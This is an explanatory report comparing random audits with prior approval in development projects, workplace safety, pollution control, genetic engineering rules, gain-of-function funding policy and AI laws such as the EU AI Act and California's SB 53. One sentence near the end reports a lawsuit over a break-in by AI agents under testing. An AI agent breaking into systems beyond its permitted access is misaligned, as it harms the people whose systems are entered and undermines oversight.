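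Olken measured theft as the difference between what a village said it had spent on its road and what the road should have cost. His team estimated that cost without relying on the villages' accounts or the auditors' reports. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The team also built four short test roads to find out how much material is lost when nobody steals any.

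On average about 24% of the spending was missing. The guaranteed audit reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, which Olken calculated more than justified the audits' cost. But almost 20% of spending was still missing in the villages that knew auditors were coming. Most of the auditors' findings concerned procedure and would not have proved theft in court. Officials in these villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some switched to favouritism that the audits were less likely to stop.

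The effect in Olken's experiment came from raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%. If the effect were proportional to the increase, raising the chance to 14% would have reduced the missing share by less than one percentage point. Smaller increases might work better than that, but the experiment didn't test them. The threat also didn't seem to spread far, since villages without a guaranteed audit had similar amounts missing however close they were to a village that had one. Olken assigned audits to whole subdistricts, so he couldn't rule out an effect on immediate neighbours, which is the kind of effect Barnett and colleagues' model depends on.

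Olken also tried to get villagers to monitor the projects. His team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but average losses barely changed. The invitations reduced missing wages, which workers had a personal reason to check, but not missing materials. In some villages the team added anonymous comment forms, which helped only if schools handed them out without involving village officials.

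Complaints from volunteers in a study can trigger for-cause audits. Volunteers will probably notice a missing payment but not altered data.

### Random inspections of dangerous workplaces

California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in high-injury industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have chosen but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%). The cost of injuries fell by 26%, and the researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales.

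The comparison in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* was less random than the title suggests. According to a US Department of Labor review of the study, the researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the draw, so they had to find matching ones themselves. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip workplaces that the draw had picked. The department rated the evidence as moderate.

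The same researchers then studied a much larger lottery with a proper control group. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) listed workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate and randomly selected some for inspection. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Serious injuries at the selected workplaces fell by 3% over four years, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

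That figure probably understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it drew and inspected 24% of those it didn't draw within the next three years. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The earlier estimate was 0.8. At about $3,400 per inspection, OSHA spent between $1,400 and $4,300 per serious injury prevented, which seems cheap on either estimate.

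Every workplace in the federal draw faced the risk of inspection, whether or not OSHA picked it. The comparison therefore measures how a visit changes the workplace that receives it, but not any effect of the threat on the others. If auditors visit 1% of studies and only those studies improve, subjects in the other 99% are no safer. Workplaces also stay open for years after an inspection, so they have time to act on its advice, but a short study does not.

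### When inspectors choose better than chance

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance with pollution limits rose only slightly.

The likely reason is that the regulator already had some idea which plants were the dirtiest. When it chose where to inspect, it might visit the worst suspects ten times a year, while half of all plants got less than one visit a year. The extra random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. Duflo and colleagues used a model based on the experiment to estimate that inspections the regulator chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

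In the United States, Johnson and colleagues similarly calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted the largest benefit. Inspecting those with the highest expected number of injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

Both regulators had useful information about the places they inspected. A university would know much less about self-classified studies, because a misclassified study looks low-risk on the form. It could still audit first-time researchers more often, or studies of children and of sensitive topics, and follow up earlier violations. OSHA made a list of dangerous workplaces and then drew from it at random, which suggests a workable compromise. A university could do the same with its riskier studies and also audit a small random sample of the rest. Without that sample, a researcher who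 knew how to make a study look harmless could avoid audits.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat also requires plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Under the normal system, each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the regulator. Plants could reportedly buy a report for $200–300, often less than it would have cost to take the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement at half of 473 plants over two years:

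- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineers from an independent agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the normal system, in which plants paid their auditors, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit, and many of these were just below it. The new arrangement made such false readings 80% less likely. The improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors, because some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying them.

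The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from accurate reports. The plants already had to undergo yearly audits, and the experiment improved their behaviour by making the reports believable. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they could not say how much each contributed, but evidence from the second year suggested that linking auditors' pay to accuracy helped.

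### Which of these conditions hold in research

FDA inspectors don't depend on the companies they inspect for their pay, but universities usually audit their own researchers and share the researchers' interest in avoiding a scandal. Following the model of the Gujarat experiment, a national fund could pay auditors and assign them to universities at random, and a second team could repeat some of their work. This would cost more than reading a sample of registration forms, but universities would find it much harder to choose a lenient auditor.

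Independent evidence is easier to find in some fields than in others. The engineers in Indonesia could dig up the road, and those in Gujarat could take their own pollution readings. Hospital charts and stored blood samples can provide such evidence in drug trials. But in a small interview study, the researcher may have written every record. An auditor could contact the people interviewed if the researcher kept their names, but couldn't do this for an anonymous survey.

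The FDA has disqualified few researchers, so a bad finding may not lead to a penalty. Prosecutions were also rare in Indonesia, but auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, where officials could lose their neighbours' respect. Barnett and colleagues think the risk of a poor report might be enough to influence scientists, whose careers depend on reputation. This is plausible if other scientists see the report, but they often don't, since journal articles seldom mention what FDA inspectors found.

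### Audits tried in research laboratories

Science Foundation Ireland, a public funder, introduced random audits of laboratories in 2014 to check experimental details and data. In 2018, Barnett and colleagues were still calling for a first trial in perhaps five to ten randomly chosen laboratories, to see how researchers would react and what auditors could learn.

*Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing* (Kurreck, Castaños-Vélez and colleagues, 2020) describes several kinds of audit tried by a neuroscience department of about 100 people in 12 research groups at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Auditors from a certification agency checked whether the department's management system met an international standard, but they did not examine the research in depth, and the scientists found their visits unhelpful.

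Audits by people who understood the work went better. In one, staff asked each of the 12 groups how and where it stored its raw data, suggested improvements, and checked about three months later whether the changes had worked. In another, researchers from Munich examined the design and methods of a Berlin project. Both sides learned from the exchange, although it took a lot of time and suitable auditors were hard to find. The department also set up an anonymous system for reporting errors, and Kurreck and colleagues say the same errors seldom recurred.

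These audits show that scientists can examine one another's laboratories without wrecking their working relationships, which partly answers Davis's worry about trust. They do not show that audits deter anyone, because the department had no comparison group and Kurreck and colleagues judged success partly by whether staff accepted the audits. Kurreck and colleagues also excluded anyone unwilling to take part, and concluded that audits work properly only when participation is voluntary. An audit system that replaced prior approval could not give researchers that choice, because those with something to hide would be the most likely to decline.

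## Genetic engineering and pathogen research: notice for most work, approval for the most dangerous

Biologists who modify genes have worked for almost 50 years under rules that require prior approval for only part of what they do. A microbe that has escaped and spread can't be brought back, so there is more reason to require approval in this field than in most. Yet researchers may start some genetic engineering experiments on the day they file a notice, and many others without telling anyone. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, sets these rules as a condition of its funding. In 2026 the US government began to tighten them. It banned federal funding for some research on pathogens, and NIH proposed to stop letting researchers start experiments on notice alone.

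### Six categories of experiment

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers have joined together and that can copy itself in a living cell. An institution that takes NIH money for such work must have a biosafety committee of at least five people, including two outsiders who represent the surrounding community. Unlike an IRB, which protects the volunteers in a study, a biosafety committee also has to consider everyone who might be exposed to the organism if it escaped.

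The rules use two scales. Risk groups describe the microbe, from group 1, which does not make healthy adults ill, to group 4, which is likely to cause serious or fatal disease that doctors usually cannot prevent or treat. Biosafety levels, also numbered 1 to 4, describe the laboratory's precautions. The current guidelines, from NIH (2024), use both scales and the type of work to sort experiments into six categories.

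| Category | What must happen before the start | Example |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | Approval by the NIH director, after at least 15 days of public comment, and by the local committee | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to control it, if it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally |
| III-B | Approval by an NIH office and the local committee | Cloning the gene for botulinum toxin |
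| III-C | Approval by the local committee and any other regulators | Putting recombinant DNA into a patient |
| III-D | Approval by the local committee | Adding genes to a microbe in risk group 2, 3 or 4 |
| III-E | None; the researcher files a notice when the work starts | Creating a genetically modified mouse that needs only the lowest level of containment |
| III-F | None, and no notice | Cloning most kinds of DNA in a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria |

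Less dangerous work can also require approval. Risk group 2 contains microbes that rarely cause serious disease, but modifying one still requires the committee's permission. The notice category covers work that fits none of the other five categories, and this work must be safe enough for biosafety level 1.

The committee still reviews every notice, but it may do so after the experiment has begun. The random audits that HHS outlined in 2011 would have covered only a small share of the forms, so this category is much stricter. The committee is also likely to find a mistake while the researcher can still stop the experiment.

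### How the requirements loosened

The first guidelines, in 1976, were much stricter and banned some experiments. Two years earlier, leading biologists had called for a pause in parts of the work because nobody knew whether bacteria carrying foreign genes could cause new diseases.

Most of the later loosening concerned *Escherichia coli* K-12, a strain of gut bacteria that laboratories have grown since the 1920s and that survives poorly in people. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists concluded that foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. NIH, then directed by Donald S. Fredrickson, greatly eased the containment rules for the strain in January 1979. The National Library of Medicine's introduction to an *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary* attributes the change to a growing realisation that these experiments did not pose the hazards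 scientists had feared. In 1979 a team that tested the danger directly reported that K-12 carrying the DNA of a mouse virus did not infect mice that ate the bacteria or received them by injection.

NIH again lowered the physical containment requirements for some experiments with the E. coli strain K-12 in January 1980. About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used the strain, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), so evidence about this one organism could justify looser rules for a large share of the field. Today researchers can clone most DNA in K-12 without notifying anyone. The exemption doesn't cover DNA from microbes in risk groups 3 and 4, according to the University of Oregon's summary.

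Outsiders took part in these decisions. At the end of 1978, 14 new members joined the committee that advised NIH on the guidelines, and six of them were not biologists. The committee discussed each proposed change in public before the director decided.

NIH had therefore required approval in advance and dropped the requirement as evidence came in. Critics of ethics boards want to relax prior approval for surveys and interviews too, but they have mostly had to argue that harm appears to be rare under the existing system. The K-12 experiments were better evidence because they tested what would happen if containment failed. But they don't support relaxing the rules on pathogens, which, unlike K-12, survive in people.

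### Who classifies an experiment, and who notices a mistake

The researcher assesses the risk first and decides whether the work belongs in the notice category. For experiments in the approval categories, the committee then assesses the risk itself. The guidelines describe risk assessment as "ultimately a subjective process" and make "motivation and good judgment" the main protection, because no list can cover every possible experiment.

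The system is weakest for exempt work, which requires no registration. If a researcher wrongly treats an experiment as exempt, a committee or auditor has no record to find, whereas an experiment wrongly put in the notice category still comes with a form that the committee can question.

Several checks can reveal mistakes in other work. Committees must periodically review the research at their institution, and biological safety officers inspect laboratories. An institution must have such an officer if it works at biosafety level 3 or 4, grows modified organisms in large volumes, or alters organisms so that a gene spreads through a wild population. Anyone may report a violation. Researchers and institutions must report significant violations, accidents and illnesses to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. NIH commits to inspecting laboratories at the highest containment level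 periodically, but others only as it thinks necessary, so it will usually learn of an ordinary laboratory's mistakes only if somebody there reports them.

NIH can suspend, limit or end funding for the project and for all other recombinant DNA research at the same institution, or it can require its own approval for any or all of the institution's recombinant DNA projects. Klitzman and Appelbaum proposed something similar for researchers who fail an audit, but NIH's version can also slow down colleagues who did nothing wrong. That gives colleagues a reason to watch one another, and perhaps also to keep quiet about violations they notice.

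The rules cover privately funded projects at any institution that receives NIH money for this kind of research. A company that receives no such money is only encouraged to follow them.

### A proposal to end starting on notice

In August 2026 NIH published a draft policy to replace the guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes three categories that together cover all research on hazards to human health, including unmodified pathogens. All three would require approval before work begins.

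For low-risk work, one member of the biosafety committee could give that approval. Current rules do not allow a member to approve research on the committee's behalf, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). A researcher who modifies a harmless microbe might therefore wait for one member's approval instead of a full meeting. But researchers who can now start as soon as they notify the committee would have to wait for that approval too.

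The draft's effect on work that is now exempt is less clear. It covers modified cells and microbes only where the research poses a known or potential risk to human health. A researcher might conclude that routine cloning in E. coli K-12 poses no such risk and needs no approval, while a cautious university might send it for review anyway. The policy would no longer cover genetically modified plants.

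The draft would also make accidents and violations much more visible:

- Institutions would notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 30 days.
- Starting work without the committee's approval would be a reportable violation at every biosafety level.
- Institutions would publish their incident reports, including reports of lesser incidents that NIH did not need to see, and keep them online for at least five years.
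- A separate national centre would collect voluntary, confidential reports of near misses. NIH could not use these to punish anyone unless the incident had caused an infection or a release.

The last provision makes sense because punishment discourages people from admitting mistakes, and a safety officer can learn from a near miss what to fix before anyone falls ill. NIH has already increased openness by requiring institutions to post the minutes of biosafety committee meetings held since June 2025, as the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) page explains.

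Comments on the draft closed on 19 October 2026. The new policy would take effect six months after NIH published a final version.

### From extra review to a ban on funding

Some experiments deliberately make a pathogen more harmful, easier to catch or able to infect new species. Scientists call this gain-of-function research and use it to predict how viruses may evolve and to design vaccines. An accident could start an outbreak.

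A US government policy issued in May 2024 covered research whose results could readily be misused to cause serious harm, and research expected to create or enhance a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Researchers first judged whether their own projects qualified. If a project did, the institution reviewed the risks, and the funding agency decided whether and how the work could go ahead. Even the riskiest projects could receive funding after enough review.

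The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement policy and directed agencies to suspend funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The order also required agencies to add new penalties to grants and contracts, including a ban of up to five years on receiving federal funding for life sciences research.

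Agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, and about half concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the paused work was on antibodies and was not directly related to making a pathogen more dangerous. Delay was one of the main complaints about ethics boards, and pausing a broad category of research can delay useful work in the same way.

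The replacement came in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules
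- weakening useful immunity or making a vaccine less effective
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- helping it survive, spread or pass between hosts
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that has died out

An agency can fund research that "could potentially" lead to one of these outcomes only after an independent federal body has reviewed it. Researchers therefore have to distinguish a substantial risk from a mere possibility, often before anyone has done the experiment. The policy counts an outcome as possible when relevant experts would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", but not when they consider it highly unlikely. Competent virologists could easily disagree about which category a project falls into.

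*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) points out that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. A list is easier to apply, because researchers know which microbe they are working with, but it misses dangerous work on unlisted microbes. The new definitions cover that work but make it harder for researchers to classify their own projects.

The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long argued for stricter oversight of this research, but he told reporters that the new policy could be too lax or too strict, as Huxiu reports. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it would discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function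 research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

### What the 2026 policy checks before and after

The policy relies mainly on prior approval, but it also includes one of the few random audits of self-classification in US research rules.

| Stage | Check before funding | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher declares the project safe | The institution certifies the declaration, and the funding agency reads it | The federal review body may audit up to 25% of such declarations a year at random |
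| Researcher declares it potentially dangerous | A local committee weighs risks and benefits; the federal body then advises the agency, ideally within 90 days | The local committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the safety plan |
| Project turns out to be more dangerous than expected | None possible | The researcher stops at once and reports within 24 hours |

The 25% limit sets no minimum, so the federal body may audit none. At the full rate, a false declaration would be over 20 times as likely to be selected as a study at the median accredited academic organisation. Auditors would still not examine three out of four false declarations. An annual audit may also come after the researcher has made the pathogen.

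Researchers and institutions that violate the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for new life sciences funding for up to five years. Grants must also make compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who obtains money dishonestly. The act also lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, so a laboratory technician would have a financial reason to report a false declaration that the auditors never saw.

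Whether the funding ban deters false declarations depends on what a researcher would lose by answering honestly. If the researcher only wants to avoid the 90-day review, a 5% chance of detection would be enough by the deterrence condition, because a five-year ban lasts about 20 times as long as the review. If auditors checked 25% of declarations and recognised half of the false ones they checked, the chance of detection would be 12.5%.

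If the project falls under the outright ban, a researcher who answers honestly loses the whole grant. A researcher caught lying to get a five-year grant would lose that grant and perhaps five more years of funding, or about twice what the lie gained. To deter lying, the chance of detection would then have to exceed 50%, which random audits alone can't reach at a maximum rate of 25%. Damages under the False Claims Act would lower that threshold, and the agency should catch some false declarations before any money arrives, because it reads every one. But the ban gives researchers a stronger reason to misclassify the most dangerous work than the old system of extra review did.

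Researchers can also face the five-year ban for failing to recognise that their work has become dangerous. SACHRP argued in 2011 that people who misclassified a study in good faith should face no sanctions. A harsher rule may make researchers more careful about ambiguous results, but it may also discourage them from looking closely at results they would then have to report. Because the policy lets agencies treat a researcher's violation as the institution's own, universities have reason to send even doubtful cases for review. They reacted with similar caution after HHS suspended research at several of them around 2000.

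The funding penalties do little to constrain private laboratories. Institutions that take federal life sciences money must report dangerous work even when others pay for it. Institutions that take none are only encouraged to follow the policy, though ignoring it may count against them if they later apply for federal money. According to the policy, stopping such research everywhere would require a new law. The policy also leaves computer-only work largely unrestricted, including the design of new biological agents, until somebody proposes to make them.

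The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to publish detailed guidance, and institutions until January 2027 to set up their committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, kept flagged projects on hold until the guidance and the review body were in place. Nobody will know for some time how many false declarations the audits find.

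### When researchers did not ask or did not report

In July 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into the bone marrow cells of two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He did not have his university's approval. He later explained that he had expected the recombinant form of the genes to work better. The experiment did not seem to help or harm either patient. After an investigation, Cline lost federal grants and resigned as head of his division. The rules requiring prior approval did not stop him, so a permission system also needs a way to find people who proceed without approval.

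A laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while helping with an experiment in February 2006. Federal law required the university to report the infection promptly, but it took more than a year to do so, and reported it after the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, had asked for its records. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention then halted the university's work on the most dangerous agents, and inspectors found further violations. The university paid $1 million to settle the case. Public incident reports of the kind NIH proposed in 2026 would make such outside checks easier, although an institution that hides an infection from the government probably wouldn't post it online.

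NIH funded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The grant required EcoHealth to stop and tell NIH immediately if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In one experiment, mice infected with a modified virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH concluded that EcoHealth should have reported this at once. EcoHealth replied that it had described the work in a routine progress report in 2018 and that the data did not show the kind of growth the condition covered. It submitted a later report almost two years late, and it could not supply the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks when NIH asked for them.

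NIH reviewed EcoHealth's project in advance and set a numerical limit, but it relied on the researchers to report when they had crossed it. In January 2025, about seven years after the 2018 progress report, HHS barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, from federal funding for five years. If the modified virus had escaped in the meantime, the penalty would not have contained it.

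## AI laws that rely on self-classification, logs and fines

In 2011 universities objected to letting researchers classify their own studies. The European Union's AI Act lets companies classify their own software, even when it can affect who gets a job or a loan. A company that decides its system is not high-risk can sell it without asking permission, but must write down its reasons and file a short notice. An authority may later overrule the decision and fine the company. California and New York also let AI developers go ahead without permission, but require them to publish safety plans and report incidents. In 2026 the US federal government began checking some models before release, under rules it has not published.

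### How a company decides that its system is not high-risk

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and imposes extra duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that needs outside safety testing, such as certain medical devices, and others because their use appears in Annex III, a list that covers hiring, education, credit, policing, migration and other sensitive areas.

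The company that sells a system under its own name, known as the provider, can claim an exemption from the Annex III list. The system must not pose a significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, part of its online guide to the Act, the provider must also intend the system to do at least one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
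- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their job performance.

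Suppose a company launches a program called SortCV in 2028. Annex III covers software that analyses or filters job applications. The first version of SortCV only rearranges each application into a standard layout, so the company classifies it as performing a narrow procedural task, probably correctly. A year later the company adds a score out of 100 that predicts how well each applicant would perform. SortCV now profiles people, which makes it high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision, but the company doesn't change the classification.

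Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, write technical documentation and ensure people can oversee the system. In most areas of Annex III they then certify their own compliance, so the company behind SortCV would not have needed anyone's approval even if it had classified the product correctly. The company has a stronger reason to misclassify than a researcher who wrongly calls a study exempt, because it avoids the cost of the safeguards for as long as it sells the product, while the researcher mostly avoids a wait.

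The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on these decisions by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May. The law firm Gowling WLG advises that, under the draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category with a disclaimer or a narrow description. Under the Act, sales material also counts as evidence of what a system is for. If advertisements promise that SortCV will find the best candidates, an inspector can use them against the company's claim that the system only tidies up documents. Auditors of university research rarely have such public evidence.

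### What goes into the register

Before launch, the company must document why it considers SortCV not high-risk, and it must give that assessment to a national authority on request. It must also enter the system in an EU database. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what the entry must contain: contact details, the system's name and intended purpose, the exemption condition the company relies on, and whether the system is still on sale.

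Until July 2026 the Act also required a short summary of the provider's reasons and a list of the countries where it sold the system, as the deleted lines in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII* show. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed both requirements to cut paperwork. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have abolished this registration, but the final law kept it as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

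The cut saves companies little work, because they still have to write the full assessment. It also makes the register less useful to others. An authority that wants to compare the reasoning behind 500 entries now has to request 500 documents. A rejected applicant could look up SortCV and learn that the company relies on the "narrow procedural task" condition, but not why it thinks the condition applies.

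### Logs that a misclassified system need not keep

High-risk systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetimes. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that help people monitor how a system operates and recognise when it may have become dangerous or changed substantially. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, the Act requires the logs to include at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For a hiring tool, the provider must decide for itself which events are relevant.

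Providers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The same minimum applies to organisations that use a high-risk system, according to aai-institute's *Record keeping*. US institutions must keep the paperwork for human research for at least three years after a study ends. If a company keeps only the minimum, an authority that inspects a hiring tool after two years of use will have logs for only the last six months.

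The logging duty applies only to high-risk systems, so by leaving SortCV in the lower category, the company also avoids having to create the records that would best show how the program treats applicants. An authority that reclassifies SortCV can make the company keep logs from then on, but may never learn how the program scored people before. Employers might still have some of the earlier scores. If they don't, the main record from that period would be an assessment that the company wrote to justify the lower classification.

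### How an authority reclassifies a system

Suppose a rejected applicant complains that SortCV gives low scores to people over 50. Each EU country has authorities that check products already on sale. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 80*, such an authority must evaluate a system's classification once it has "sufficient reason" to think the system is high-risk. It can ask the company for its assessment, and then proceeds as follows:

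1. If the authority finds that SortCV is high-risk, it orders the company to meet the high-risk requirements and may set a deadline.
2. If employers in other countries probably use SortCV too, it informs the Commission and the other member states.
3. The company must correct every affected system that it has supplied in the EU.
4. If the company misses the deadline, the authority can fine it and restrict SortCV or take it off the market.

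The company also faces a fine if the authority establishes that it misclassified SortCV to avoid the high-risk requirements. Article 80 provides no fine for a company that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time. But the authority has to prove a motive, which can be difficult. An internal email warning that the new score counts as profiling would be strong evidence. Without one, the company could say it had misunderstood the rules, particularly if it had a plausible assessment on file.

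These evaluations are for-cause audits. Authorities may also carry out "appropriate checks" using the database, but the Act requires no random sample and sets no minimum audit rate. Authorities could easily start by requesting the assessments for a few dozen randomly chosen entries. If one entry in six were wrong, as in the sample of exempt university studies, 20 requests would very probably include at least one wrong entry.

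The Digital Omnibus gives some of this work to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. If one company or corporate group made both SortCV and the general-purpose AI model it is built on, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, would normally supervise SortCV. The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, order a company to give it access to a system, and appoint independent experts and auditors. It must also publish its decisions on violations, including the companies' names and any penalties. Publishing these decisions could matter as much as the inspections, because doctors and other researchers seldom learned what FDA inspectors had found.

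The AI Office has five years to act on a violation. It can order a company to keep all relevant data, but by then the company may have deleted logs older than six months.

### How large the fines can be

The main ceiling on fines is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. The higher of the two applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. The ceiling for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, with the same distinction by size.

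The Digital Omnibus extended the more lenient rule to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized enterprises. The table applies the deterrence condition to companies that would each save a hypothetical €200,000 by misclassifying a system.

| Company | Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of that fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or medium-sized | €40 million | €1.2 million | over 16.7% |
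| Small mid-cap, before the amendment | €100 million | €15 million | over 1.3% |
| Small mid-cap, after the amendment | €100 million | €3 million | over 6.7% |
| Large | €2 billion | €60 million | over 0.3% |

Even rare checks could deter the large company if its saving is that small. The small company would need to face a one-in-six chance of the maximum fine to be deterred, and the authority may well impose less, since it must consider factors such as intent, cooperation and the harm done. If an authority checked 5% of systems, recognised 80% of the violations in them and could prove a bad motive in half of those, the chance of a fine for deliberate misclassification would be only 2%. Lower fines keep a mistake from ruining a small firm, but the Act must then depend on complaints and frequent checks to control the firms that fines deter least.

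Failing to document or register an exemption is not among the offences that carry the €15 million ceiling. National laws must set the penalties for it, although the AI Office can impose fines up to that ceiling in the cases it handles.

### No cases yet

Nobody has tested any of this on a real misclassification, because the classification rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety laws. The EU said it did this because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The Omnibus did not postpone the correction procedure, which started on 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*, so authorities can already correct classifications that companies are not yet required to make.

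The delay also gives companies a reason to launch early. The high-risk rules will not apply to a system already on the market in December 2027 unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. If the company had released SortCV with its scores in 2027, it could have kept selling the same design to private employers without the safeguards.

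The AI Act does not apply to AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

### Published safety plans in California and New York

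California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some of the work the EU leaves out. It applies to developers of the most powerful models and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including those from using a model inside the company. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those internal risks.

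Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Neither law requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model.

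When nobody reviews work in advance, auditors have no approved plan to compare it with, but a published framework can partly fill that role. Under SB 53, anyone can read what a company promised, and the company breaks the law if it doesn't do it. But the company writes the framework itself, and cautious lawyers may prefer vague promises because precise ones, such as stopping an experiment when a test reaches a certain score, are easier to break. Neither state requires an outside audit, so officials will depend mostly on the companies' own reports and on whistleblowers, whom SB 53 protects from retaliation.

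SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a single maximum fine in California would cost it less than a day's revenue. Lawsuits may worry companies more. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a break-in by agents the company was testing.

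### Federal checks before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which brought the federal government closer to prior approval. According to Reddy (2026), *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and other cyber tasks. Developers could then voluntarily submit an unreleased model and ask whether it was powerful enough to fall under the framework. If it was, the government would get access up to 30 days before release. Drug companies must wait 30 days after sending the FDA the plan for a first trial, but the FDA can legally stop the trial.

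Under the order, the government cannot formally stop a release. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* cites a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". According to Just Security, the president could not have imposed such a requirement without authority from Congress.

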